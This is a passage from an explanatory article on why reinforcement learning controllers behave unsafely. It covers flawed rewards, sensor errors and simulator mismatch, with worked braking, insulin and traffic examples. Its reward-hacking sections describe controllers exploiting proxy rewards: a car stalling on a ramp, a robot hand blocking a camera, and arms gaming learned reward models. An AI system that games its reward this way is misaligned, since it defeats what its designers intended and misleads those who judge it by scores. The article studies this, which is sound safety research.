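# Flawed rewards, sensor noise and simulator mismatch as causes of unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning controllers

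## The control loop and the three places where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers, learned rules (usually called policies in the research literature) that steer a car, balance a walking robot, time a traffic signal or set the dose of an insulin pump. Such a controller can become dangerous even when its code has no bugs and its learning algorithm works well. Its reward may leave out something that matters, its sensors may give inaccurate readings, or the real system may respond to its actions differently from the simulator in which it learned.

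### How the loop works

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to stop a car for pedestrians who might or might not step into the road. Every 0.1 seconds the controller receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's recent positions relative to the car, then picks one of four actions: no braking, or braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². The car responds, the pedestrian moves, new readings arrive, and the cycle repeats until the car stops, passes the pedestrian or hits them. A newer design by Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, uses the same loop but replaces the position readings with a dashboard camera image and the four actions with a single number between −1 and 1 for brake and throttle.

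The state is the true condition of the system, in this case the actual positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. The observation is what the sensors report of the state. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The reward is a number that scores each step, using a formula that somebody has to write. The formula in Chae and colleagues' system has two penalties. One discourages early braking and grows with the square of the distance to the pedestrian. Slowing by 1 m/s incurs a penalty of 1.7 points at 40 m and 0.5 points at 20 m. The other penalty applies to a collision and is about 102 points at 15 m/s.

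Put together, these parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the problem. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T(s, a, s′) and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" refers to an assumption about memory: the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so the earlier history adds nothing. The controller's task is to maximise the expected value of

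r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the same sum results if the run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step.

The choice of γ matters for braking. At ten decisions a second, a collision 2.5 seconds ahead is 25 steps away. With γ = 0.99, the collision penalty keeps 78% of its weight in the current decision, but with γ = 0.9 it keeps only 7%.

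Chae and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates, for each available action, the total discounted reward that will follow. The controller takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for that action a little towards the sum of the reward received and the discounted estimate for the best next action. Over many runs, the effect of a collision spreads back to the estimates for the decisions that led to it. Collisions were so rare in the training data that learning was unstable, so the team kept a separate store of them to reuse in training.

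The score settled after about 2,000 runs, and a pedestrian walked in front of the car in about half of them. Nobody would train a controller this way on a real street. Engineers train mostly in simulators because real-world data are scarce and the consequences of a harmful action are unacceptable (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*). Simulators also offer easier conditions than the real world. The advantages of a perfect one include full visibility of the system, zero latency and no consequences for bad actions (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*). After training, engineers usually stop the controller from learning further and install it, and from then on it applies what it learned in the simulator.

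### A car with 25 centimetres to spare

Take a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 6 m/s². That is close to the middle braking action in Chae and colleagues' system, and equal to the emergency braking that Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, a benchmark for traffic-signal controllers, assign to vehicles in rain. A car at speed v with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop:

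15² / (2 × 6) = 225 / 12 = 18.75 m

The stop takes 2.5 seconds.

Suppose the controller's reward increases with speed, penalises collisions and has no other terms. In the simulator, the car avoids the obstacle if it starts braking more than 18.75 m away. Within that safe range, braking later gives a higher reward because the car travels fast for longer, so training moves the braking point closer to the obstacle. This controller has learned to brake at 19 m, and the car stops 0.25 m from the obstacle.

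The example is idealised. If the controller acts ten times a second, a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m between decisions, so a real system could not choose its braking point this precisely. Chae and colleagues' controller usually stopped about 5 m short. But in its simulator the 19 m controller never hits anything, however long it is tested. Its safety depends on three assumptions: that contact is the only outcome worth penalising, that a sensor reading of 19 m means a true distance of 19 m, and that the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s² from the moment of the command.

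### Where each fault enters

The reward enters the loop during training. The true objective is what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the number they give the learning algorithm to maximise. Any difference between the two is reward misspecification. It can arise because the designers forget a term or cannot compute it. Al Rafi and colleagues built one test in which the true objective counts near-collisions between vehicles, which their training simulator cannot calculate, so no reward written inside that simulator could have included them. A fixed controller does not use its reward after installation. By then the fault is part of the learned rule, and perfect sensors and a perfect simulator would not remove it.

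Sensor faults occur between the state and the observation. Al Rafi and colleagues write the observation as o = h(s), where h stands for everything the sensors do to the state s, and a fault means that h differs between training and deployment. A plain Markov decision process cannot represent this because it assumes that the controller sees the state itself. A partially observable Markov decision process extends it with a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation for a given action and resulting state.

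Kaelbling and colleagues use a robot in a corridor of four squares to show how a controller can handle uncertain observations. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. A command to move east works nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot moves west; if a wall is in the way, it stays put. At the start the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three plain squares. It moves east and does not see the goal. Applying the transition rule and then discarding the cases in which it would have seen the goal gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After another move east, again with no goal in sight, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The sensor reading was the same both times, but the robot is now probably in the fourth square. A component that does this arithmetic is called a state estimator, and its best guess of the true state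 is a state estimate. Kaelbling and colleagues caution that the best guess alone is not enough in general, because the right action can depend on how uncertain the guess is. The 19 m controller has no state estimator and treats each reading as correct.

The remaining fault is in the transition rule, where the same action in the same state leads to a different next state in deployment than in the simulator. Worn brakes, a heavier load or a wet road can cause this mismatch.

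Al Rafi and colleagues, like Da and colleagues before them, count the gap between the action a controller requests and the action the system executes as a fourth source of trouble. It is simpler to treat this gap as part of the transition rule. If the system always turns a requested action a into some other action g(a), the controller faces an ordinary decision process with the transition rule T(s, g(a), s′). Delay breaks the Markov assumption, because the next state then depends on an earlier command, but enlarging the state restores it. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) adds the queue of pending actions to the state. At each step the oldest action in the queue takes effect and the newest joins the end, which gives a Markov decision process without delay but with a different transition rule. An optimal controller for the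 enlarged process is also optimal for the delayed one, a result that *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) traces to Altman and Nain (1992).

Including the queue of pending actions in the state adds computation, because each step of delay multiplies the number of states by the number of actions. A delay of 0.3 seconds in a system with four brake settings and ten decisions a second makes the state space 64 times as large. A controller trained without delay has no such queue in its input, which is why an unmodelled delay counts as a mismatch with the simulator.

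This sorting is partly conventional. Derman and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is slow to interpret its surroundings and then slow to apply its brakes, and note that the two kinds of delay are mathematically equivalent. A late camera frame could therefore go under sensors or under the transition rule. Researchers disagree about whether the faults are separate in their effects as well as in the notation.

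### Safety failure and loss of performance

A safety failure is a breach of a physical or medical limit, whether or not anyone gets hurt, or a harm that the designers meant to avoid. Examples of such limits from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues are system temperature, a robot's contact force, the strength of a drug dose and a patient's allergies. A loss of performance is a worse result on the task with no limit breached, such as when the car stops 6 m short of the obstacle and the passengers lose half a second. Touching the obstacle at walking pace is a safety failure, even if the trip was faster.

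Whether behaviour is unsafe depends on the limit the designers set. Chae and colleagues set theirs at 3 m from the pedestrian and counted anything closer as a collision. The car that stops with 0.25 m to spare fails by that standard, but the limit in the braking example is contact.

The distinction also affects how to read the evidence. Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the difference between a controller's scores in the simulator and in the real system on any chosen measure. Al Rafi and colleagues use average travel time for most of their tests. On that measure, a controller that adds several minutes to every journey has a large gap but may have endangered nobody, while a small average gap can hide a rare crash. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that in many applications respecting safety can matter much more than maximising returns.

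A single reward blurs the two, since it sets a price on harm. At 102 points a collision is expensive, but enough points saved elsewhere would pay for one. The constrained Markov decision process keeps separate accounts. It adds a safety cost c(s, a), which counts violations, and a cost budget B, the most the designers will allow. In the form that Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses, the controller must maximise expected reward subject to

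E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T−1, a_T−1) ] ≤ B

over a run of T steps. The E, for expected value, is a weakness. Let a collision cost 1 and set the budget at 0.01 per trip. A controller that crashes on one trip in a hundred meets the constraint exactly. Tomashevskiy's objection is that a controller can satisfy the budget on average and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour, in settings where a single bad manoeuvre is enough.

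Stricter versions of this constraint exist, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ones. Some, called chance constraints, cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Others require, with probability 1, that the cost stay under a threshold at every step. Wachi and colleagues relate this second kind to the control barrier function from control theory, which is non-negative on safe states and helps to find actions that keep the system in them. Stricter constraints are generally harder to satisfy. Chance constraints are also hard to solve directly, so most work on them relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

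None of these formulations removes the three faults by itself. The designers also have to write the cost function, and can leave something out of it. If the controller learns in a simulator, it learns to stay within the budget under the simulator's sensors and physics. The 19 m controller satisfies even the strictest formulation in the simulator, with a cost of zero on every run.

### Four views on the remedy

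Researchers disagree about where in the loop to intervene. Some correct the objective by repairing the reward or adding a safety cost, so that the controller that scores best in training is also the one its designers want. Others use robust training, which prepares the controller for the worst disturbance in a specified set, or domain randomisation, a looser version that trains it across many simulators with randomly varied physical parameters. A third group estimates the actual conditions, such as the true distance behind a noisy sensor reading or the real grip of the road, and bases the action on those estimates. A fourth group accepts that the controller will sometimes be wrong and places a safety filter after it, a separate component that changes or blocks any action that would break a safety condition.

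## How a flawed reward makes a capable controller unsafe

The 19 m controller had a reward with two terms, speed and collisions. A fuller reward is hard to write. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a good drive depends on: progress, travel time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Somebody has to measure each of these and combine them into one number, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would not agree on the weights. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no safety standard, including the well-known ISO 26262 and SOTIF, defines safety in a form that a designer could put into a reward.

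Designers therefore settle for a proxy that is easier to measure or easier to learn from. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that designers usually picture ordinary behaviour and choose a measure that tracks the objective in those conditions. Average speed, for example, is a sensible proxy for short journey times as long as people are driving, because faster traffic gets them home sooner. Other proxies speed up learning. Most of the value of a drive comes at its end, too late to show the algorithm which of thousands of decisions helped, so designers use reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane.

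Training then ranks controllers by the proxy alone. While the proxy and the true objective agree, raising one raises the other. But in a large set of possible behaviours, some score well only because of errors in the proxy, and a search for the highest score tends to select them. A more capable learner is more likely to find these behaviours, which a weak one may miss. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of automated cars that stop on a ramp and never join the highway, which raises the average speed of everyone else. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data on their driving would not have exposed the flaw.

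### The price of a crash

One wrong number is enough. Suppose the car reaches a junction with a blocked view. Stopping to look costs 5 points of time. Driving straight on saves those points and causes a crash once in 50 trips. The designers have set the crash penalty at 100. Compared with stopping, which scores 0, driving on has an expected score of

5 − (1/50) × 100 = 5 − 2 = 3

The controller always drives on and crashes on 2% of trips. More training would not change this, because driving on is the better choice under the current reward. Stopping has the higher expected reward only if 2% of the crash penalty is more than 5 points, so the penalty must exceed 250 points.

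In general, the penalty has to exceed the points saved divided by the probability of a crash. A penalty just over 250 is enough at this junction, but where driving on causes one crash in 1,000 trips, the controller takes the risk unless the penalty exceeds 5,000. Any finite penalty implies a tolerated crash rate, so designers who pick a round number like 100 are also choosing that rate, probably without working it out. Discounting can raise the break-even penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, it rises from 250 to about 3,500 if the time saving counts at once and the crash comes 25 steps later.

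Knox and colleagues did the same kind of sum for published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave rewards that the team could apply to two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. The team then looked for the chance of arrival, p, at which setting out and staying parked earn the same:

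G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total undiscounted reward for a trip. Converted into kilometres per crash, even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where nobody expects road safety, and the human figures are rough, but a factor of 2,000 is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if those figures were well off.

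Thirteen of the 19 papers also used reward shaping. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Such tuning probably catches obvious faults, and Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. But they suspect the final controller usually trains for longer than the ones the designers watched while tuning.

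Later work continues these habits. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and steering smoothness among commonly used reward terms. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a high reward for speed taught a simulated car only to accelerate, and its runs quickly ended in collisions. The team cut that reward. At a later stage the cars changed lanes endlessly, so the team added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane.

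Recent rewards can still favour driving when a collision is likely. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these final rewards count and a parked car gets 0, setting out has a higher expected reward than staying parked even when seven trips in ten end in a collision with another vehicle and the other three arrive. The break-even chance of arrival is 10/35, or about 29%. The system may have other safeguards that make up for this.

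*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) varies the collision penalty between simulated drivers to produce a varied population. Each driver draws a number C between 0 and 1. It loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second and gains 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches. A driver with C = 0.1 therefore loses as many points in a collision at 15 m/s as it gains from one waypoint. In the resulting population, some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignore them.

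A heavier penalty could repair the reward, but it can also teach a controller never to move, because the controller crashes often early in training. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues say designers can start with a controller that already drives reasonably, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The relative size of penalties also matters. In the simulated driving trials of *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), penalising collisions more heavily than traffic violations led to reward hacking, presumably because the controller could avoid a collision by committing a violation with a smaller penalty. Thresholds cause similar problems. One early design in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) made the car stop too early, and when the team lowered the thresholds,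 the car avoided the penalty entirely and learned to break traffic rules.

### When a reward is hackable

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of when this is possible. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a controller π can expect under a reward function R₁, and J₂(π) for its total under R₂. The pair R₁, R₂ is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of controllers, if the set contains two controllers π and π′ for which

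J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one total and lowers the other. If the set contains no two such controllers, the pair of rewards is unhackable. In the junction example, R₁ is the proxy, with its crash penalty of 100, and R₂ is a true objective in which a crash is as bad as 100,000 points of delay. Switching from stopping to driving on raises the proxy total from 0 to 3 and lowers the true total from 0 to −1,995.

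Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because a plan with a higher proxy score never cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Wrong weights can also be harmless or harmful. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that values them equally never ranks a worse plan above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5 points to the owner.

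That robot has eight possible plans, but a controller that chooses its actions at random, with adjustable probabilities, has infinitely many settings. Skalse and colleagues proved that the condition for unhackability is much stricter over the set of all such controllers. A pair of reward functions is then unhackable only if both rank all the controllers in the same order or one gives every controller the same score.

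A controller's total reward is the sum, over every state and action, of the reward there multiplied by how often the controller ends up there, with later visits counting for less. Each controller can be treated as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function as a direction in which the total rises. If the proxy reward and the intended reward have even slightly different directions, and the controller can be adjusted slightly in every direction, then some small adjustment raises the proxy total and lowers the intended one. Considering only controllers with nearly the best proxy score does not prevent this, because that set also has room for small adjustments.

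*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why the true result often improves before it gets worse. The possible controllers fill a many-sided solid, and training climbs towards the corner with the highest proxy total. If the proxy and true rewards are roughly alike, the first part of the climb raises both totals. When the path reaches the surface of the solid, it has to turn and follow that surface, and a later turn can make the true total fall. In experiments on small artificial problems with randomly drawn rewards, the true total rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases as optimisation increased. This result can't be used to estimate how often a reward written by an engineer would fail.

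The formal definition has a similar limit, because almost any practical reward counts as hackable under it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose an alternative definition of reward hacking that starts from a base controller, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states the base controller visits and the actions it takes there. Hacking occurs when a controller trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base controller. This definition excludes absurd proxies and gives a clear threshold for harm, but it does not cover a controller that extra training has made worse if that controller still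 does better than the base.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Whether hacking does occur is a question for experiment. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic study, using four simulated tasks:

- **Traffic.** The controller sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers, and sees only those cars and their nearest neighbours.
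- **Epidemic.** Each day it tightens, loosens or keeps the current one of five stages of COVID restrictions, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
- **Insulin.** Every five minutes it reads the last four hours of a diabetic patient's glucose levels and doses, then chooses the next dose.
- **River Raid.** It flies a plane in an Atari video game.

The team wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks, of three types. A proxy with the wrong weights includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with the wrong concept measures something other than the goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. The team trained controllers on each proxy, using networks whose sizes spanned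 a ten-thousandfold range in some tasks, and scored the results on the true objective.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true result get worse in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
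| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | Weights | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| River Raid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Weights | No |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Concept | Yes, gradually |

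Five of the nine proxy rewards led to a lower true reward, and in four of those the change was sudden. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. Past a certain network size, the controller behaves differently, and the proxy reward jumps while the true reward drops.

The merging car is an example of such a change. The true objective includes short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed. Controllers with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Those with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there, which scores well because the other cars keep their speed. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 30 m/s and one is on the ramp. If it merges and everyone slows to 25 m/s, the average speed is 25 m/s. If it stands still, the average is 300/11, or about 27 m/s, but that car never completes its commute. Nothing in the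 smaller networks' behaviour indicated that this would happen. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a related failure in simulated traffic agents, where an early version raised its speed score by stalling most of the cars.

In the epidemic task, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, so it did well on health and the economy. But it imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which raised the political cost that the proxy reward left out.

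The insulin controller did its assigned job well. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. Even so, the larger network's treatment cost more overall. That is a worse result for a patient who has to choose the cheapest plan, though a patient who can afford it might well prefer the larger network. Whether the reward is misspecified therefore depends on whose objective we treat as the true one.

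Network size was the main test of capability. Pan and colleagues also tried three others, each in a single task:

- **Longer training.** In River Raid, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. The proxy was the one that gave smooth movement too little weight, which had caused no harm when the network grew.
- **Finer actions.** The team rounded the traffic controller's acceleration to coarse or fine steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
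- **Better observations.** More frequent random testing gave the epidemic controller a more accurate picture of infections. The true reward fell slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy.

The last two results are weaker evidence of hacking than the first because the proxy reward did not rise in either. But they show that more precise control and better information may not help when the reward is wrong.

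Four of the eight proxies did no harm as networks grew. In the River Raid task with a penalty for shooting, for example, larger networks flew more skilfully and survived longer, so they collected more points, which was the true objective. The harmless proxies included three of the four with wrong weights but only one of the four with the wrong concept. Misjudging importance may therefore be less dangerous than measuring the wrong thing, but eight cases are too few to tell.

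A proxy can look sound on the behaviour that designers have seen and still fail on the behaviour that training produces. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, once early in training and once at the highest proxy score. Hacking occurred even where the correlation was strongly positive. The merging car, the most vivid example, was atypical because it was the only case with a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive correlation between speed and short commutes in the merging task, but they measured it on ordinary human-like driving.

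Laidlaw and colleagues came closer to physical danger than in the earlier examples when they reversed the insulin task, making the patient's health the true objective and using a proxy that put too much weight on the price of insulin. A controller could give only slightly less insulin than an ordinary one at each decision and still let typical glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range, because the shortfalls added up. Scored as a penalty on the true objective, the result of training on this proxy was about eight times as bad as the base controller's, compared with 25 times in traffic and 2.4 times in the epidemic. Training on the true reward beat the base controller in all three tasks, so the tasks were learnable and the flawed rewards caused the poor results.

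### Reward hacking in robots

Leaving a term out of the reward can push a machine to its mechanical limits. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 m tall, using settings from a robot that turns at the hips. Those settings had no penalty on the waist joint, and the waist turned to its 45° limit and stayed there on every step. If a reward has no term for a joint, the joint's position depends on incidental effects on balance or speed, and if those effects all push one way, the joint moves until it reaches its end stop. The faulty controller had better training results than the corrected one, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of runs against 5.3%, so anyone choosing by the training log would have picked it.

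The same robot crept forward whenever commanded to stand still. Its reward for matching the commanded speed was exp(−v²/σ²), where v is the speed error and σ was 0.5 m/s. This curve is almost flat at its peak, so creeping at 0.2 m/s still earned 85% of the maximum. Any small advantage from moving, such as easier balance, outweighed the lost reward. Bora's results come from one simulated robot, but many walking robots learn from rewards of this shape.

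Other robots learn from a model that scores camera images by how well the task is going. This removes the risk of a wrong reward formula, but the model's mistakes become part of the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case from 2017 in which people, rather than a model, judged through a single camera whether a simulated robot hand was holding an object. The controller learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it.

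In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure on a physical robot arm whose task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained one set of controllers in simulation on scores from Robometer, a learned reward model, and another set on the simulator's own record of task completion. They ran 120 trials of each on the real arm. Before this training, the arm opened the right drawer in 10.8% of trials and a wrong one in 8.3%. Training on Robometer's scores raised success to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures to 24.2%. Training on true completion raised success to 20.0%, with wrong-drawer failures at 10.0%. The wrong-drawer failure rate was therefore 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer's scores than with true completion, though the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

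The success rate rose, so a team that tracked only that would have missed the problem. The reward model also looked accurate, since it scored most failures far below successes. In simulation, before training, its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Most failures scored low because the arm achieved very little. When training penalises large departures from the starting controller, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above it, so both became more common, while attempts that achieved little became less common. Successes scored only slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, which was not enough to prevent the harm.

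Whether this is reward hacking depends on the true objective. The controller improved if only success counts, but it may have become worse if opening the wrong drawer is worse than doing nothing. Other experiments by Luo and colleagues are less ambiguous. In one simulated arrangement of a block-stacking task, training on Robometer's scores raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. With stronger optimisation on the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and the success rate fell.

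*Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the model of that name, describes the same error in a rival model, RoboReward, which often gave full marks when the robot handled the wrong object. A controller trained on those marks often dropped the corn into the dish rack instead of the pot. Stronger general-purpose models also give flawed rewards. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) used models including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro as the only source of reward for robots learning from scratch. The robots soon found behaviour that earned high scores without completing the task. Across 40 tasks, controllers trained on these scores succeeded at fewer than ten. Controllers trained on scores from the team's own model, built to judge progress from video, succeeded at 24.

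## How sensor noise pushes a safe controller past its limits

A controller with a perfect reward can still do harm if it acts on wrong readings. The 19 m controller has 25 cm to spare, so the car hits the obstacle whenever the reading that triggers the brakes is more than 25 cm too long. How often that happens depends on the error's size, direction and duration.

### Kinds of sensor error

Random noise changes from one reading to the next and averages to zero. Bedside blood glucose meters behave roughly like this. Their errors are typically 10% to 30% and centre on zero, according to *Continuous glucose monitoring in neonates*.

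A constant bias pushes every reading the same way. The US medical regulator, the FDA, describes a recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors that read too low, which can lead patients to eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. By 7 January 2026 the manufacturer had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. Another FDA notice covers Libre 3 sensors that read too high, which creates a risk of severe low blood sugar. Both notices concern decisions by patients, but *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* points out that an artificial pancreas, which sets insulin doses automatically, faces the same two risks.

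Drift is a bias that changes slowly. Vettoretti, Battocchio and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor*, compared 79 Dexcom G6 glucose sensors with laboratory blood tests over the sensors' ten-day life. The formula that fitted best was

reading = (a₀ + a₁t + a₂t²) × G + b₀ + noise

where G is the glucose level in the fluid under the skin and t is the time since insertion. The factor in brackets changes as the sensor ages, and each sensor has its own values. Drift is hard to notice from the readings alone. The neonatal review warns that a monitor can show a steady level while the patient's blood glucose is falling.

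In a dropout, the sensor stops reporting. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tests a robot arm with two forms of this fault, a camera image that goes black and one that freezes. A frozen image is probably harder to detect because it looks normal. Glucose sensors can also lose their connection temporarily, or give a brief false reading when something presses on them. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) describes sharp false drops followed by a quick rebound. Controllers often respond to a false drop by cutting the insulin dose, so the patient's actual glucose rises.

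In a worst-case analysis, engineers assume only that a sensor's error never exceeds some bound, and then work out which error within it would do the most harm. They often apply this to cameras whose images pass through a neural network, since the errors of such systems follow no simple formula. According to Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, these errors vary with the state of the system, so random noise of a fixed size describes them badly. A fixed bound large enough to cover every error is safe, but it can make a controller too cautious. If a camera's distance error is up to 3%, it can reach 1.2 m at a range of 40 m but only 3 cm at 1 m, so a car that always allows for 1.2 m can't park close to a wall.

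### Bad readings in the braking example

If the true distance is x when the reading reaches 19 m, and x is less than the 18.75 m the car needs, it hits the obstacle at a speed of

√(2 × 6 × (18.75 − x))

When the reading is 1 m too long, the braking distance x is 18 m and the car hits the obstacle at √9, or 3 m/s. A reading 1 m too short makes the car stop 1.25 m from the obstacle, which delays the passengers very little. Impact speed depends on the square root of the shortfall in braking distance, so even a small shortfall matters. A car that brakes 10 cm too late hits the obstacle at 1.1 m/s.

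| Sensor error | Effect on the 19 m controller |
|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.5 m, one reading decides | Hits the obstacle on 31% of approaches |
| Constant bias, 1 m too long | Hits it every time, at 3 m/s |
| Drift, 1 cm longer each day | Stops in time for 25 days, then hits it every time |
| Dropout, reading freezes for 0.1 s just before 19 m | Brakes at 17.5 m and hits it at 3.9 m/s |
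| Worst case within 0.5 m | Brakes at 18.5 m and hits it at 1.7 m/s |

The 31% failure rate is based on the assumption that the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The car fails if the error exceeds 0.25 m, which is half a standard deviation, and this happens 31% of the time. Cutting failures to one in 1,000 requires a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, or about 1.55 m, so the car must brake at about 20.3 m. That shortens full-speed driving by only 1.3 m, but training with perfect readings gives a controller no incentive to brake even that much earlier.

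A real car would take many readings. Suppose it takes 100 a second, brakes at the first one that is 19 m or less, and keeps braking. It now fails only if every reading stays above 19 m until it is too late to stop. With independent errors of the same size, that happens on about 5% of approaches. Filtering, such as averaging several readings, also reduces independent noise. Neither extra readings nor filtering helps against a constant bias, because every reading is wrong in the same way.

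### Why the best controller has no slack

The car in the example has only a small margin. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* that training with a cost budget favours controllers with no margin at all. They call a problem tempting if some controller that exceeds the budget earns more reward than any controller that stays within it. Driving is usually tempting, because speeding saves time. Liu and colleagues proved that in a tempting problem the best controller within the budget uses all of it.

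The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the budget is five violations per run, and the best permitted controller supposedly earns 100 points with two violations. A reckless controller earns 130 points with 32 violations. Now build a third controller that picks one of these at random before each run, choosing the reckless one 10% of the time. Its averages are

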